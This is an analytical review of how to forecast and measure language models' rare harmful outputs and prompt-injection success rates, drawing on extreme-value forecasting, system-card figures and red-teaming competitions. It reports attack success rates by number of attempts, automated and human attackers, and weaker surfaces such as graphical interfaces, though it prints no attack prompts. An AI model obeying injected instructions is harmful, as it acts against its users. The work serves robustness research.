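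Extrapolations need to be scored on both error and coverage, the share of prediction intervals that contain the observed result. Error is best measured on a logarithmic or logit scale, so that misses at low rates count. A single success is weak evidence that 95% intervals are accurate, because intervals with only 50% coverage would also succeed half the time. Those intervals would succeed in ten independent tests in a row about once in a thousand tries, while intervals with true 95% coverage would do so about 60% of the time.

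Judging forecasts by coverage alone favors wide intervals. A standard score for 95% intervals corrects this by adding the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which it missed, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecast is 2% to 4% and another is 0.1% to 20% (illustrative numbers), with distances measured in base-ten logarithms. If the true rate is 3%, the narrow forecast scores 0.3 and the wide one 2.3. If the true rate is 5%, the narrow forecast scores 4.2, which is worse than the wide one's 2.3.

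### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports a large held-out test of curves plotted against the number of queries. A developer might test a thousand queries before release, while the deployed model answers billions. Each query has some probability p of producing a forbidden output, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p.

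Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the score −ln(−ln p) follows the one called Gumbel, which gives

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

They fit c and k to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend the line. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4.5). The exponent of ten shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a p of about 0.3%. The formula has the same form as the power law of Hughes and colleagues, but it describes a single worst query instead of the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds.

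The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to 100 to 1,000 of these and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, using four Claude models from 2024. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling responses. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all queries. The errors in this table are in base-ten logarithms.

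| Forecast | Extreme-value error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, from 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50, but nearly all of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relied on a single forecast would risk a large error.

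The extreme-value forecasts of the highest p were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Overestimating p is the safer error. The log-normal's poor result here doesn't contradict its good record in Biroli's test from 100 to 10,000 attempts. Biroli assumed that −ln p is normal, whereas the log-normal forecast here assumes that −ln p is log-normal. Biroli's forecast also depended on fitting the hardest requests accurately, while Jones and colleagues' depended on the easiest.

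A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, which is a more realistic measure. The logarithmic error fell to 0.17, but the absolute error rose to 17 percentage points because these probabilities were much larger. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues gave no intervals and left uncertainty estimates to later work, so they scored only error. But their 72% figure implies that a band extending a factor of ten on each side of their forecasts would have covered 72% of the results. The longest extrapolations had few independent trials, because 100,000 queries contain at most one separate set of 50,000 or more for each substance and model.

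The test also varied only the number of queries. The small and large samples came from the same generator, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's responses. The test is good evidence that the tail of a known distribution can be extended by two or three orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show what happens when attackers change their approach or a new model replaces the old one.

### What system cards report

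System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain the closest thing to a curve for deployed models. According to a spring 2026 comparison by the news site VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt injection success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI published a single score, and Google published no injection results.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an early set of these figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. These three rates are enough for a small held-out test. Each of these curves passes exactly through the first two.

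| Curve | Forecast for 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Power law in −ln S | 68% |
| Logit line | 84% |
| Beta spread | 85% |
| Measured | 63% |

All three forecasts are too high, whereas fixed-exponent forecasts of repeated sampling were mostly too low. The forecasts here are probably too high because a benchmark draws its attempts from a limited pool of known attacks, so later attempts add less than fresh ones would. If the benchmark has about 40 scenarios, the measured rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, but the last two forecasts still fall outside that range. The test covers only one model, and the two fitted points are also uncertain.

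Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports later figures from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.1% for each of three models. With 100 attempts, it was 9.6% for Opus 4.8, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 4.8% for Mythos 5, a difference that a single-attempt test would have missed. These rates may not be comparable with the older figure of 63%, because Anthropic has since dropped the part of the benchmark in which the user is the attacker. Anthropic also considers the benchmark close to saturated.

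It has since moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injections. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 gives these rates.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

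The ranking of models depends on the attack. In another test from the same system card, Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When the models used reasoning and had no extra safeguards, Shade succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 2.7% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 was the most robust Claude model on the first test, but here it did far worse than Sonnet 5, a model from a less capable class.

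### When the rate changes but the model doesn't

A few models appear in more than one test, so we can see how much the measured rate changes when the weights stay the same.

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 15 injection attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | Attacks, scenarios and fallback |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (same weights), per coding attempt | 0.45% | 9.70% | Fallback, and probably the attacker |
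| Mythos 5, per browser attempt | 0% | 29.7% | Safeguards around the model |

The 2.0% in the first row comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's next card added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and reported 4.8%. It also included fallback for the first time, where a classifier can pass a risky request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Fallback could explain much of the second row. In June, Shade's success rate on Opus 4.8 was 7% with reasoning turned on and 17% with it off, so requests that fell back to Opus 4.8 may have raised Fable 5's rate. A retrained attacker is the other likely cause. The third row is the easiest to explain because Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced the browser rate from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero, with no change to the model.

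The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on the injection benchmark, from 6.5% to 1.0%, is smaller than the second and third of these changes. Both figures come from the same set of attacks, so they compare the two products fairly. They aren't evidence for a curve in model size, because training data, safety training, classifiers and possibly size all change between releases, and Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts. A developer that kept model size fixed but improved its safety training every few months would report the same falling series in its system cards.

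Attackers change too. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI trained a stronger attacker because its latest models had saturated the common robustness evaluations. Attack success rates tracked across models will drift toward zero if the old attacks are kept as they become outdated, and will jump whenever better attacks replace them.

### Public competitions

Competitions avoid part of this problem because many people attack many models during the same few weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) is the organizers' report on a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant that must refuse an illegal purchase. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model on every target behavior.

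The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One attempt was enough to break a model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, with large exceptions. GPT-4.5, which the organizers describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

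The successor also required that the model's final response show no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates divide successes by all attempts, including early experiments by beginners, so they don't correspond to points on a curve of success rate against attack effort. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants would have broken the model in about 80% of the 37 scenarios that counted. They broke it in 35%, so the successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios.

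The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. Dziemian and colleagues correctly call this weak and not significant, but 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong benefit from capability or a modest harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The researchers conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than capability.

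Within a model family, larger or newer models appear more robust, but both comparisons have flaws. Among the Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus, so the rate fell as capability rose. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and only Haiku had reasoning turned on. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had designed some of those attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. For this reason, Anthropic now excludes models targeted in these competitions from its benchmark comparisons.

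Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents in production. The scenarios and models change each time, so measuring a trend across rounds would require keeping some models and attacks the same.

### Did the small-model curves predict any of this?

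The results above neither confirm nor refute the curves from classifiers and chatbots of at most 14 billion parameters, because calculating a numerical prediction for a deployed system requires figures that developers don't publish. Canale's exponent of 0.60 requires defense compute and model size, and the slopes below 1 that Howe and colleagues measured require defense compute.

Some of the qualitative findings do match. Howe and colleagues found that size alone had no consistent effect on robustness and that adversarial training mattered far more. In the competitions, too, the training recipe seemed to matter more than capability. Howe and colleagues also found that robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. VentureBeat reports an extreme case from the Opus 4.6 system card. Prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when the model operated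 a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

This agreement is weak evidence for the curve, because many security researchers would have made the same guesses without fitting one, and capability is a poor substitute for parameter count. Stronger evidence would be a correct numerical prediction that could have been wrong.

A developer could run such a test by training at least four sizes of model on the same data with the same safety recipe, turning off the surrounding classifiers, and giving one attacker a fixed budget against each. Before testing the largest model, it would publish a forecast with an interval. Even if the result fell inside the interval, the forecast would apply only to the attack family it was fitted on. We can't use a curve for added strings of tokens to predict the success rate of instructions hidden in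 a web page, or a curve for one automated attacker to predict that of the people who enter these competitions.
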